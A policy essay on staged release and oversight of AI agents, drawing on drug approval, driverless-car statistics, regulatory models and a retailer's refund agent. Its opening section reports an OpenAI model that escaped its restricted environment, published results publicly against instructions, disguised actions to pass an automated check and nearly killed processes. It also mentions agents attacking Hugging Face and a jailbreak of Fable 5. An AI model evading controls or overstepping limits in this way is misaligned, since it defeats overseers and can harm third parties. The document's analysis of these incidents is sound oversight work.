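OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what the company learnt from limited use of a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring.

OpenAI's earlier tests had missed the effects of the model's persistence. Previous models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, then published its results on a public website. OpenAI had told it to share them only inside the company, but the task instructions were to publish them. In another case, the model disguised its actions to get past an automated check. OpenAI's controls had mostly judged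 one action at a time, so they could miss a series of individually acceptable steps that led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user reviews what happened.

To check these changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The severity ratings look lenient, though. One of the misses rated low-severity was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that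 machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

The episode supports early limited use in one respect, because a small monitored group revealed a serious fault before any customer had the model. But OpenAI learnt of the fault through unauthorised actions, one of which reached the public. OpenAI quickly closed the model's submission, but others had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same competition cited it. Publishing a good idea about training small models did little harm, but if the model had published customers' addresses instead, OpenAI could not have recalled those either.

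Real use was also probably not the only way to expose this fault. The model published its results during an internal evaluation, so a long enough test in a properly closed environment might have revealed the same persistence. OpenAI concluded that tests should be as long as real tasks.

The lessons also didn't protect everyone. OpenAI published this account on the day it concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face during a separate test. In August OpenAI acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they grow more capable. Finding faults through limited internal use therefore becomes less safe with each new model, unless containment improves at least as fast as the models' capabilities.

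### How far driverless cars would have to drive

Driverless cars show why an organisation may be unable to gather all its safety evidence before release. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove they were safe. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would need to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

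That is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. It would also require about 96 deaths, because the precision depends on the number observed. Less serious harm is easier to measure because it is more common. A few million miles without an injury would show that the injury rate was no higher than for human drivers.

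A larger fleet of 10,000 cars would drive the 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks, but putting that many cars on public roads is closer to a release than to a test before one. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, about three people would die over that distance.

In RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and her colleague David Groves then compared road deaths under two policies, one allowing the public to use driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver and the other waiting until they are much safer. The stricter standards were 75% and 90% safer, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the short-term scenarios and in all the long-term ones. The difference was thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands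 over 30. Kalra told Fronteras Desk, in *Waiting For Perfect Self-Driving Cars Could Cost Lives*, that the difference was sometimes half a million lives.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve faster once people use them, which RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* cites as one reason for it. About 35,200 people died on American roads in 2015, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*. If driverless cars did all the driving, cars that were 10% safer would save roughly 3,520 lives a year and cars that were 90% safer would save roughly 31,680. One year with the safer cars would therefore save as many lives as nine years with the first ones, so it matters a great deal how soon the safer cars arrive. If developers could improve the cars just as quickly with simulations and a small test fleet,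 most of the advantage of early release would disappear.

The cars also have to be 10% safer, and Kalra and Paddock had shown that no practical amount of test driving could demonstrate a 10% reduction in deaths. A regulator would have to infer it from injuries, minor crashes and simulations. If the cars were 10% more dangerous, an early release would cause extra deaths until somebody noticed, which would take a while because deaths are rare.

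RAND's argument applies to an agent only if both assumptions hold. Customer use will improve the refund agent only if somebody finds its errors, works out their causes and persuades the supplier to fix them.

### Mandatory testing and liability

A developer may also release too early because other people suffer most of the harm. In an earlier version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) modelled a developer that can try an algorithm on a few people in a first period and then release it to everybody or withdraw it. They assume the trial fully reveals the harm.

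Let *u* be the total benefit to users, all of which the developer collects through the price, and *h* the harm that each person suffers. There are *N* households, and the developer suffers the harm too, like one more household. An unregulated developer counts only its own share of the harm, so after a trial it releases the algorithm if

*h* ≤ *u*.

For society, the release is worthwhile only if the total harm is no greater than the benefit:

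(*N* + 1) × *h* ≤ *u*.

Suppose that releasing an algorithm gives its developer a benefit of 10 but does a harm of 4 to the developer and to each of nine households (invented figures). The total harm is 40, so nobody should release the algorithm. But the developer releases it anyway, because its own share of the harm is only 4.

A regulator could make the developer pay for the harm to the nine households, which is 36. The developer would then face the full 40 and withdraw the algorithm. A company can't pay more than it has, so the model also includes a case where the developer's payments are capped at its revenue of 10. Even this limited liability is enough after a trial, because the developer would lose all its revenue and still suffer its own harm of 4, so it would again withdraw.

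Before a trial, limited liability is too weak. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the algorithm does a harm of 20 to each person, and otherwise it does none. The expected total harm is 0.1 × 10 × 20 = 20, twice the benefit, so the algorithm needs a trial first. The developer sees this differently:

- It expects to pay 0.1 × 10 = 1, because its payments stop at 10 even in a disaster.
- It expects to suffer a harm of 0.1 × 20 = 2 itself.
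- It expects to earn 10, so it releases the algorithm to everyone without a trial.

The regulator therefore has to require the trial, and liability then gives the developer the right incentive to release or withdraw the algorithm. Guerreiro and colleagues show that requiring approval without liability doesn't work as well, because developers would still design riskier algorithms than society wants. Mandatory trials delay some algorithms that would have been safe to release at once, but little is lost if the trial is short compared with the algorithm's useful life.

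The 2026 version drops some simplifying assumptions. In the new model, a trial may reveal nothing, especially with few users, and some uncertainty remains even if it succeeds. Developers are also more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. In the example above, a developer that puts the chance of disaster at one in 100 would still skip the trial even if it had to pay for all the harm, because it would expect a total cost of only 2.

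Guerreiro and colleagues therefore no longer rely on liability. Under their new policy, the regulator limits the number of users in the first period, then uses the results to decide whether to approve or withdraw the algorithm. It sets the limit by weighing what it is likely to learn from the trial against the harm to the whole population that it expects from each additional user. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview as a real example, and note that people had earlier thought it implausible that companies would restrict a release to learn about social risks.

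Their policy is different if nobody can reverse the release. The regulator then couldn't act on the results of a trial, so it should allow the release only if the expected benefits already exceed the expected harms. This applies to publishing a model's weights, but not to the refund agent, which the retailer can switch off even though it can't undo a serious error.

These models are good at showing how incentives go wrong, but the regulator still has to measure harms such as political polarisation and compare them with benefits, which is the hardest practical work. Even a simpler harm, such as misdirected refunds, takes the retailer weeks to count.

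### A limit on scale that moves with the evidence

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a regulator in a weaker position. The developer learns about its technology in private, and the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the rule with the best worst-case result combines a fixed entry fee with a hard limit on scale, below which the developer can experiment freely.

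Below the limit, the regulator has no reason to distort the developer's decisions with further taxes. The developer is more enthusiastic than the regulator, so if it has seen enough to want to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. The limit is for cases where the developer has become confident enough to continue but the regulator, given the same evidence, would not.

This is especially likely if the possible harm is rare and extreme. Suppose there is an even chance that a technology is dangerous, and a dangerous one has a 10% chance of causing a visible disaster at each stage of expansion. The chance that it is dangerous after *n* stages without a disaster is

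0.9^*n* / (1 + 0.9^*n*).

After five stages, the risk is still about 37%. The developer is right to be more optimistic than before, and it may continue if it accepts any risk below 40%. A regulator that wants the risk below 10% would need 21 clean stages. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a hard limit, such weak but growing optimism can lead to arbitrarily bad results. Taxing each stage doesn't prevent this, because the developer may be just optimistic enough to keep paying.

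The regulator should raise the limit as its own confidence grows, regardless of how confident the developer is. A developer that wants to expand therefore has to produce evidence that the regulator can examine.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing from learning by waiting. Expanding a technology reveals some of its effects, but others appear only with time, as when a customer takes two weeks to complain about a missing refund. Their rule works as follows:

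1. The regulator works out how quickly it would expand the technology if it were in charge, using only what it knows.
2. It makes that path a ceiling. The developer can't go faster, but may go slower without a penalty.
3. It moves the ceiling up or holds it as new evidence arrives from use or from waiting.

A developer that goes slower than the ceiling has probably learnt something worrying. The regulator should welcome this caution, since it cares more about the harm than the developer does. It can therefore expect to do at least as well as if it had run the technology itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, for a technology with a finite number of levels, this is the only rule that gives the regulator that guarantee and no reason to abandon the rule later. By contrast, a regulator that threatens to punish a company next year may no longer want to when the time comes.

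The model assumes that the regulator can see how far the technology has spread and enforce the ceiling. It doesn't specify what the ceiling should be or who should choose it. In June 2026 the two economists thought AI might still be some way from needing such a policy, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. That judgement already looks weaker, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than six weeks later. The retailer can use the rule without waiting for a regulator. Its head of fraud prevention can set the weekly number of cases and raise it only after seeing the results.

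### Whether the follow-up happens

All these arguments depend on somebody collecting the missing evidence and acting on it. American medicine has relied on this kind of promise since 1992, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began granting accelerated approval to some drugs for serious illnesses. The FDA approves these drugs on the basis of a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, so patients get them years sooner. In return, the company must run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the drug helps, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if it doesn't.

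The trials are often late. In September 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 104 of the 278 drug applications with accelerated approval had unfinished confirmatory trials. In 35 of those 104, at least one trial had passed its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly 12 years late. Many of the other trials were not yet due, so most companies had not broken their promise. But a patient taking one of the late drugs had no good way of knowing whether it worked.

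The results for cancer drugs are less reassuring. In the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown that only 20 of them (43%) extended patients' lives or improved their quality of life. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, so at least nine of those lacked such evidence. Ten had left the market, and seven were still undecided.

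The other 26 may still have helped some patients. Some trials were unfinished, and others measured how long patients lived without their cancer growing, which may matter to patients even if they don't live longer. But the follow-up was meant to replace an indirect measure with a direct one, and regulators often accepted another indirect measure.

Once a drug is available, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they may not receive it, and the company has less reason to finish the trial because it can already sell the drug. An organisation that releases an agent early will have similar trouble completing its evaluation. If the retailer moves all its staff to other work, it loses the people whose results it needs for comparison, and nobody will want to bring them back for a test that might end the savings.

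In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require companies to have a confirmatory trial under way before they receive accelerated approval. Companies must also report their progress about every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. Requiring the trial to start early is sensible because a company can't easily put off a trial that has already begun.

Starting the follow-up trial early isn't enough, though. When the FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births, the drug's confirmatory trial had already been running for over a year. The trial ended in 2018 and found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. Patients were exposed to it for more than four years after the trial ended because the manufacturer resisted taking it off the market and the FDA still had to win the argument that the failed trial justified withdrawal.

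### What early release is worth to the retailer

Suppose the refund agent saves the retailer $4 a case and has made no serious errors in 1,000 test cases. By the rule of three, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as three in 1,000, compared with one in 1,000 for staff. If the retailer thinks the agent's true rate is equally likely to be three in 1,000 or the same as the staff's, it should expect the agent to make one more serious error per 1,000 cases than staff do. If each serious error costs $5,000, including the customer's losses, the expected loss from the extra errors is $5 a case.

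| Cases a week | Weekly saving | Expected weekly loss | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | −$10,000 |
| 1,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 | −$1,000 |
| 100 | $400 | $500 | −$100 |

A cap on cases reduces the saving and the loss in the same proportion, so if the expected loss exceeds the expected saving without a cap, it still does with one. To justify an early release, the retailer has to learn something valuable or reduce the harm from each error.

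The information from a trial could be worth a lot to the retailer. A three-week trial at 1,000 cases a week has an expected cost of $3,000. If the agent turns out to be as good as staff, full use can save $40,000 a week. The expected number of serious errors in the trial is three if the agent is as good as staff and nine if it is worse. The first-stage rule allows at most three, so the good agent would pass about 65% of the time and the worse one about 2%. After allowing for the chance of failing a good agent or passing a bad one, the retailer would gain about $12,300 on average for each week by which the trial brings forward full use.

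But the retailer could count the agent's errors in another 3,000 cases by running it alongside staff, without risking any customer's money. An early release is worth the risk only if the retailer learns something else from it, such as how customers respond to the agent's letters or whether operators stop errors when the payments are real.

The retailer can also limit the damage from each error by allowing only small refunds at first. The average cost of a serious error might then fall to $2,000. The expected loss would be $2 a case, leaving the retailer with a net gain of $2 a case. However, the retailer would learn little about large refunds from small ones, and a disclosed address would be as harmful as before.

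The retailer's accounts may also leave out losses that fall on customers. If customers bear $4,000 of each $5,000 loss, the retailer saves $4 a case and pays only $1, so it will want to release the agent at once. Guerreiro and colleagues describe the same gap. The retailer should compensate customers in full, or at least count the whole loss when deciding whether to release.

### When early release is defensible

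On this evidence, an organisation can defend an early release if it meets all of these conditions:

- It can name what it expects to learn from real use, and it has already run the affordable closed tests that could teach the same thing. A longer closed test might have shown OpenAI how persistent its model was.
- It can withdraw the agent, and it will compensate the people whom the agent harms. A trial is useless if nobody can act on the result, and an organisation that doesn't pay for the harm will start too soon.
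- Staff have tested the controls that limit the harm, including the way to stop the agent. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September, when the company needed it.
- Every operator who supervises the early cases has passed the competence check. As with keyhole surgery, practising on real people without supervision is a poor substitute for training.
- The number of cases stays under a fixed limit until someone outside the team that wants to expand has examined new evidence. A few weeks without a disaster may satisfy the team long before they should satisfy anyone else.
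- The follow-up has begun before release, with the staff and time set aside for it. It measures serious errors directly, since a low number of complaints could mislead the retailer much as a shrinking tumour can mislead a doctor.
- If the organisation misses the date or the agent fails, the agent loses its permission automatically. The people who want to keep it then have to make the case for restoring it, whereas with Makena the FDA had to make the case for withdrawal.

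The retailer's plan to let the agent pay refunds after 1,000 test cases fails the first condition, because the retailer could collect the missing 2,000 cases in about a day by running the agent alongside staff. It has a better case for postponing the training of the other forty operators, as long as, until more of them qualify, it limits the agent to the 2,000 cases a week that the ten trained operators can supervise.

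## Deciding who can permit or stop a release

Strict release conditions achieve little if the person who judges whether they have been met wants the agent released anyway. The retailer can have its head of fraud prevention make that judgment. For the most capable models, the developer, an outside evaluator or a government could decide.

### What each gains from a yes or a no

| | Developer | Outside evaluator | Government |
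| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it knows | Nearly everything there is to know about the model and its tests | Its own test results, and whatever the developer shows it | Classified intelligence about threats, and whatever developers share |
| What it gains from a yes | Revenue, and a lead over rivals | Good relations with the developer, which controls its access | Economic benefits, and a lead over other countries |
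| What it gains from a no | Less risk of an accident, lawsuits and a damaged reputation | A reputation for independence | Less risk of blame for a disaster, and possibly a way to punish a company it dislikes |
| Whether it can block | Yes | Not unless a law or contract says so | Sometimes, as with US export controls |

These incentives can lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence. Suppose a model will bring society a benefit *B* if it is safe and a loss *L* if it is dangerous, and the chance that it is dangerous is *p*. Releasing it is worthwhile if

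(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*,

so *p* has to be below *B*/(*B* + *L*). With an invented benefit of 10 and a loss of 90, society should accept a risk of up to 10%. A developer that collects the whole benefit but bears only a tenth of the loss would accept up to 10/(10 + 9), or about 53%. An official who gets credit for a tenth of the benefit but blame for the whole loss would accept only 1/(1 + 90), or about 1%.

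Better tests would improve everyone's estimate of *p* but wouldn't settle this disagreement. If *p* were 5%, the official would still refuse a model that society should want, and if it were 30%, the developer would still release one that society should refuse.

### Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India

Developers sometimes share the decision. Microsoft and OpenAI established the review process for their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. In a 2023 account of its safety practices, Microsoft said that models above agreed capability thresholds went to the board before their first release, and that the board had reviewed GPT-4.

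Microsoft reportedly quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, without the board's approval and against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the *New Yorker* investigation that reported this, which was published in April 2026 and based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

Fortune (2023) reported that on 23 November 2022 a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that its chatbot had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune linked the complaint to users in India. Semafor noted that Microsoft didn't initially disclose the test in India. Business Today (2023), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing.

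There is fairly good evidence that Microsoft tested a chatbot in India and that it gave disturbing answers. The claim that Microsoft bypassed the board depends mainly on the *New Yorker*'s sources. Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 doesn't contradict that claim, because the review could have come after the Indian test and before the wider launch in February 2023.

When Bing's chatbot reached a wider public that February, it insulted and lied to users, and Microsoft had to restrict its replies. A board following the Indian test could have asked about the forum complaint more than two months earlier.

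If the account is right, the board could refuse its approval but couldn't stop Microsoft from starting the test. An organisation can avoid this weakness by linking approval to a technical control. At the retailer, for instance, only the head of fraud prevention should be able to switch on the agent's permission to pay. A manager in a hurry then couldn't launch the agent against her advice.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

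In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI soon made the same commitment (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. The company argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but that it can let outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions.

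NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

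SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what all outside reviewers could publish, according to the same report.

METR had already begun a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and published it on 5 November. Over about 11 weeks, METR interviewed staff and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that the models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

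Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason is plausible, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead.

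Through its access, METR still learned something outsiders would have missed. Anthropic's public risk report for August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private best guess was only slightly under double, and that it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

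The difference matters because Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) said an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

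METR is willing to disagree with a developer in public, but it can't block a release. It also has some reason to stay on good terms with developers, since they choose their evaluators. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts access to models, and free use of them, from the companies it evaluates.

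Having too few reviewers is another problem. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He would still rather have six reviewers than none.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so an auditor has no standard to audit against. More staff wouldn't solve this problem. She worries that evaluators will offer private judgements that nobody else can test. This is a good reason to publish as much evidence as possible, and a reason to be cautious about giving any single evaluator a veto.

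### Government powers in December 2026

| Rule | Status | Power over a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | In use | Voluntary |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Reporting only |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Reporting only |
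| Illinois's SB 315 | Among the "recent and pending" state laws in June 2026 | Reporting only |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | In force | Testing and reporting before release; able to block once a model is on the market |
| US export controls | Used against Fable 5 in June 2026 | Able to block |

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. The agreements let the government test models before release. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which shows that such testing can be useful. But a developer can withdraw at any time, and CAISI's budget is only $15 million, according to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way. In the White House accord, the companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but no court can enforce that promise.

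California's law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model by its release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The state can fine a developer that breaks these rules, but it can't refuse a release. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the New York and Illinois measures as transparency bills too.

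A company can satisfy such a law without changing much. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own policy, and takes this as evidence that a developer may write one document for the law and another "for real".

The EU AI Act places stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has this risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, test the model (including with adversarial attacks) and reduce the risks it finds. The provider doesn't need permission to release the model, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers and make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

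In most of these places, then, a developer can still release a model that its own tests suggest is dangerous if it completes the paperwork. Export controls give the American government a much stronger power, but Congress didn't design them as a safety test for AI.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with the safeguards described earlier. Another company then found a jailbreak and told officials who hadn't taken part in the safety evaluations. Sexton cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the order followed talks between Amazon's chief executive and the officials. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so this wasn't simply a complaint from a rival.

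On 12 June, the government issued an export-control directive that effectively suspended access to Fable 5 worldwide. It also covered Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners. The models were offline for about 18 days.

Sexton says the administration didn't explain why it lifted the restrictions or what had changed to make the model safe. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic fixed the weakness or officials decided it mattered less than they had thought.

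He calls the episode ad hoc governance. The directive did not follow a systematic evaluation or a finding that Fable 5 was riskier than other models. He says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but faced no such order, and asks whether the administration wanted to punish Anthropic after its relationship with the Department of War broke down.

His comparison is weaker than it looks, because its source compares how well the two models write code, and models that are equally good at programming can have very different safeguards. But the government could have answered the suspicion by publishing its reasons, and according to Sexton it published none when it lifted the order.

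There is a reasonable case for acting quickly. If the jailbreak defeated Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, anyone could use capabilities that Anthropic itself thought too dangerous for general release. A full evaluation might have taken weeks, and people could have used the model for attacks in that time.

This argument is weaker for the suspension of Mythos 5. Its partners already had the model without those safeguards, so the jailbreak gave them little new, and the order left them without a tool for finding flaws. The argument also doesn't justify the government staying silent after a suspension. An emergency power could require the government to publish its reason within a few days, test the model by a fixed date and state what the developer must repair. Officials could still have stopped Fable 5 on 12 June under those rules.

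### Third Way's mandatory vetting

Sexton proposes that the United States test every frontier model before release and block any that fails. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and each decision to block would have a time limit. He suggests two possible reviewers.

One candidate is CAISI, which could use classified information and would need a budget of at least $100 million a year. Sexton acknowledges that government agencies can take years to make decisions, while developers release new models every few months. A president could also use the power to permit or stop releases for political reasons, as critics suspect happened with Fable 5.

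The other is a licensed private auditor, called an independent verification organisation. This could be faster and would give the White House less direct influence over the decision. But the developers would pay the auditors, who might become too lenient in order to keep their clients. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, an auditor of this kind that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development.

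Under that bill, politics could still influence the final decision. And as Sexton points out, the bill never requires anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked. A model could reach the public simply because no auditor had warned about it.

Congress could reduce political favouritism by writing the tests and time limits into law and letting developers appeal to a court. It couldn't remove favouritism entirely, because somebody would still have to interpret unclear results. A published standard would at least let a court compare the treatment of two similar models.

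### OpenAI's evaluation with a deadline

OpenAI published a different plan in June 2026. Khan (2026) examined it clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group. Under the plan, CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but couldn't block the release. If CAISI didn't finish by a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

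A deadline prevents an agency from blocking a model by doing nothing. But as Khan says, the evaluation can then affect a release only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up. As a made-up example, suppose five developers each release six models a year, and one team needs four weeks to evaluate a model. Each team could evaluate 13 models a year, so two teams would leave at least four of the 30 models without a finished evaluation at release. Even three teams could fall behind if several developers released models in the same month.

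Developers would also have little reason to answer CAISI's questions quickly, because a company that answered slowly could use up the review time and then release its model on schedule. The law could pause the deadline while CAISI waits for an answer, but CAISI and the developer would probably argue about which answers were complete.

It would be better for a deadline to force a decision. If CAISI ran out of time, it could be required to approve the model, refuse it with published reasons, or allow a small release while it finished the evaluation. Each choice would be open to challenge, whereas under OpenAI's plan an unfinished evaluation has the same effect as a good one.

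Khan also warns that developers could spend years under neither state nor federal rules if Congress cancels the state laws too early. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace them, but much of the federal system depends on tests that don't exist yet, such as an agreed measure of how far AI is improving itself. Congress can avoid this gap by keeping each state rule until its federal replacement is working.

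### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic wants an authority that can say no. In June, it proposed a federal agency that could block or withdraw a model, modelled on the aviation regulator. In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them as follows:

1. Developers would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model, use it internally or release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
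2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and audit developers. The authorities could block release, internal use or training if the risk was unacceptable, under a defined procedure.
3. Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees.
4. Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the authorities could extend the wait.
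5. Models at each level of ability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and the authorities could block training or deployment if they didn't.

States could mostly set stricter rules, and a developer that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

These gates cover training and internal use, where the July breaches happened. They would need many more expert evaluators than CAISI now has. thezvi supports much of the plan but doubts that it would constrain developers much. He says that the major developers already test their models, and that a determined company could write a risk report that met every formal requirement but revealed very little.

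Other critics think the plan would help Anthropic. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan opinion piece, argues that the auditors would come from a network of groups with personal and financial links to the company. METR has published criticism of two Anthropic risk reports, which is some evidence that the company's evaluators don't simply do what it wants. Still, the government could deal with the conflict of interest by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from a fee on all large developers.

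Khan identifies a more practical way that OpenAI's plan would favor large firms. A small company would have to start paying for audits and evaluations just as it became good enough to compete with the leaders. Anthropic's June framework partly avoids this problem. According to The Decoder, it would cover only companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

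These limits protect small firms well, but a company with little revenue could train a very dangerous model for less than $1 billion and not be covered, particularly as training becomes cheaper. Anthropic suggests reviewing the limits every year and eventually basing them on what a model can do.

### Foreign competitors

Altman thinks developers shouldn't train models without a solid safety case. This would require safeguards before a model exists, so it could delay a developer more than a review at release would. If only American companies had to wait, foreign ones could catch up. President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. In China, the *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

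Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he supports tighter export controls to preserve that lead.

This objection is stronger the longer the delay. A country six months ahead could review one model for six weeks and stay ahead, but it would lose its lead if every model waited six weeks and the delays added up. An indefinite ban is harder to defend unless other countries join it. US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want one regardless, and have a bill to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

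Foreign competition is also a poor reason not to check for the faults found in 2026, because an agent that breaks into other companies' systems during a test doesn't make the country where it was developed safer.

### Who decides at the retailer

None of these rules would require anyone to approve a refund agent, so the retailer has to give someone inside the company the power to block it. The head of fraud prevention has little to gain from approval, so she may refuse an agent that meets every criterion. The retailer should therefore give her ten working days to approve the agent or explain in writing which criterion it fails. If she misses the deadline, the agent stays at its current stage and the chief executive asks her why.

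The retailer also has to allow for decisions made outside the company. Suppose the government suspended the model behind the retailer's agent for 18 days, as it did with Fable 5. If 40 of the 50 staff had moved to other work and a refund by hand took 12 minutes, the remaining ten could handle 2,000 cases a week. The other 8,000 a week would add up to a backlog of about 20,600 by the end of the suspension, or roughly two weeks' work for all 50 of the original staff.

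The supplier might offer to switch the agent to another model the same day, but the agent would then have to go through its gates again while customers waited. It makes sense to test a second model in advance, even though the retailer may never use it.

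## Monitoring the released agent and withdrawing it

A government order took Fable 5 offline. More often, the organisation using an agent will have to notice a fault itself and stop the agent while customers are waiting. It can do this quickly only if it has prepared before release.

### What must be ready on the first day

The retailer needs a record of every action the agent takes. For each refund, the record should include the customer's message, the order the agent opened, the account it paid and the agent's version. Staff can use the version to tell whether a fault began with an update. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the record.

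A named person must be able to stop the agent whenever it is running, so it shouldn't make payments overnight if nobody is on duty. Stopping it should also take less authority than starting it. Only the head of fraud prevention can switch on the permission to pay, but any operator should be able to switch it off. Stopping the agent by mistake when it is in full use would delay about 1,400 cases a day, which is inconvenient but does no lasting harm.

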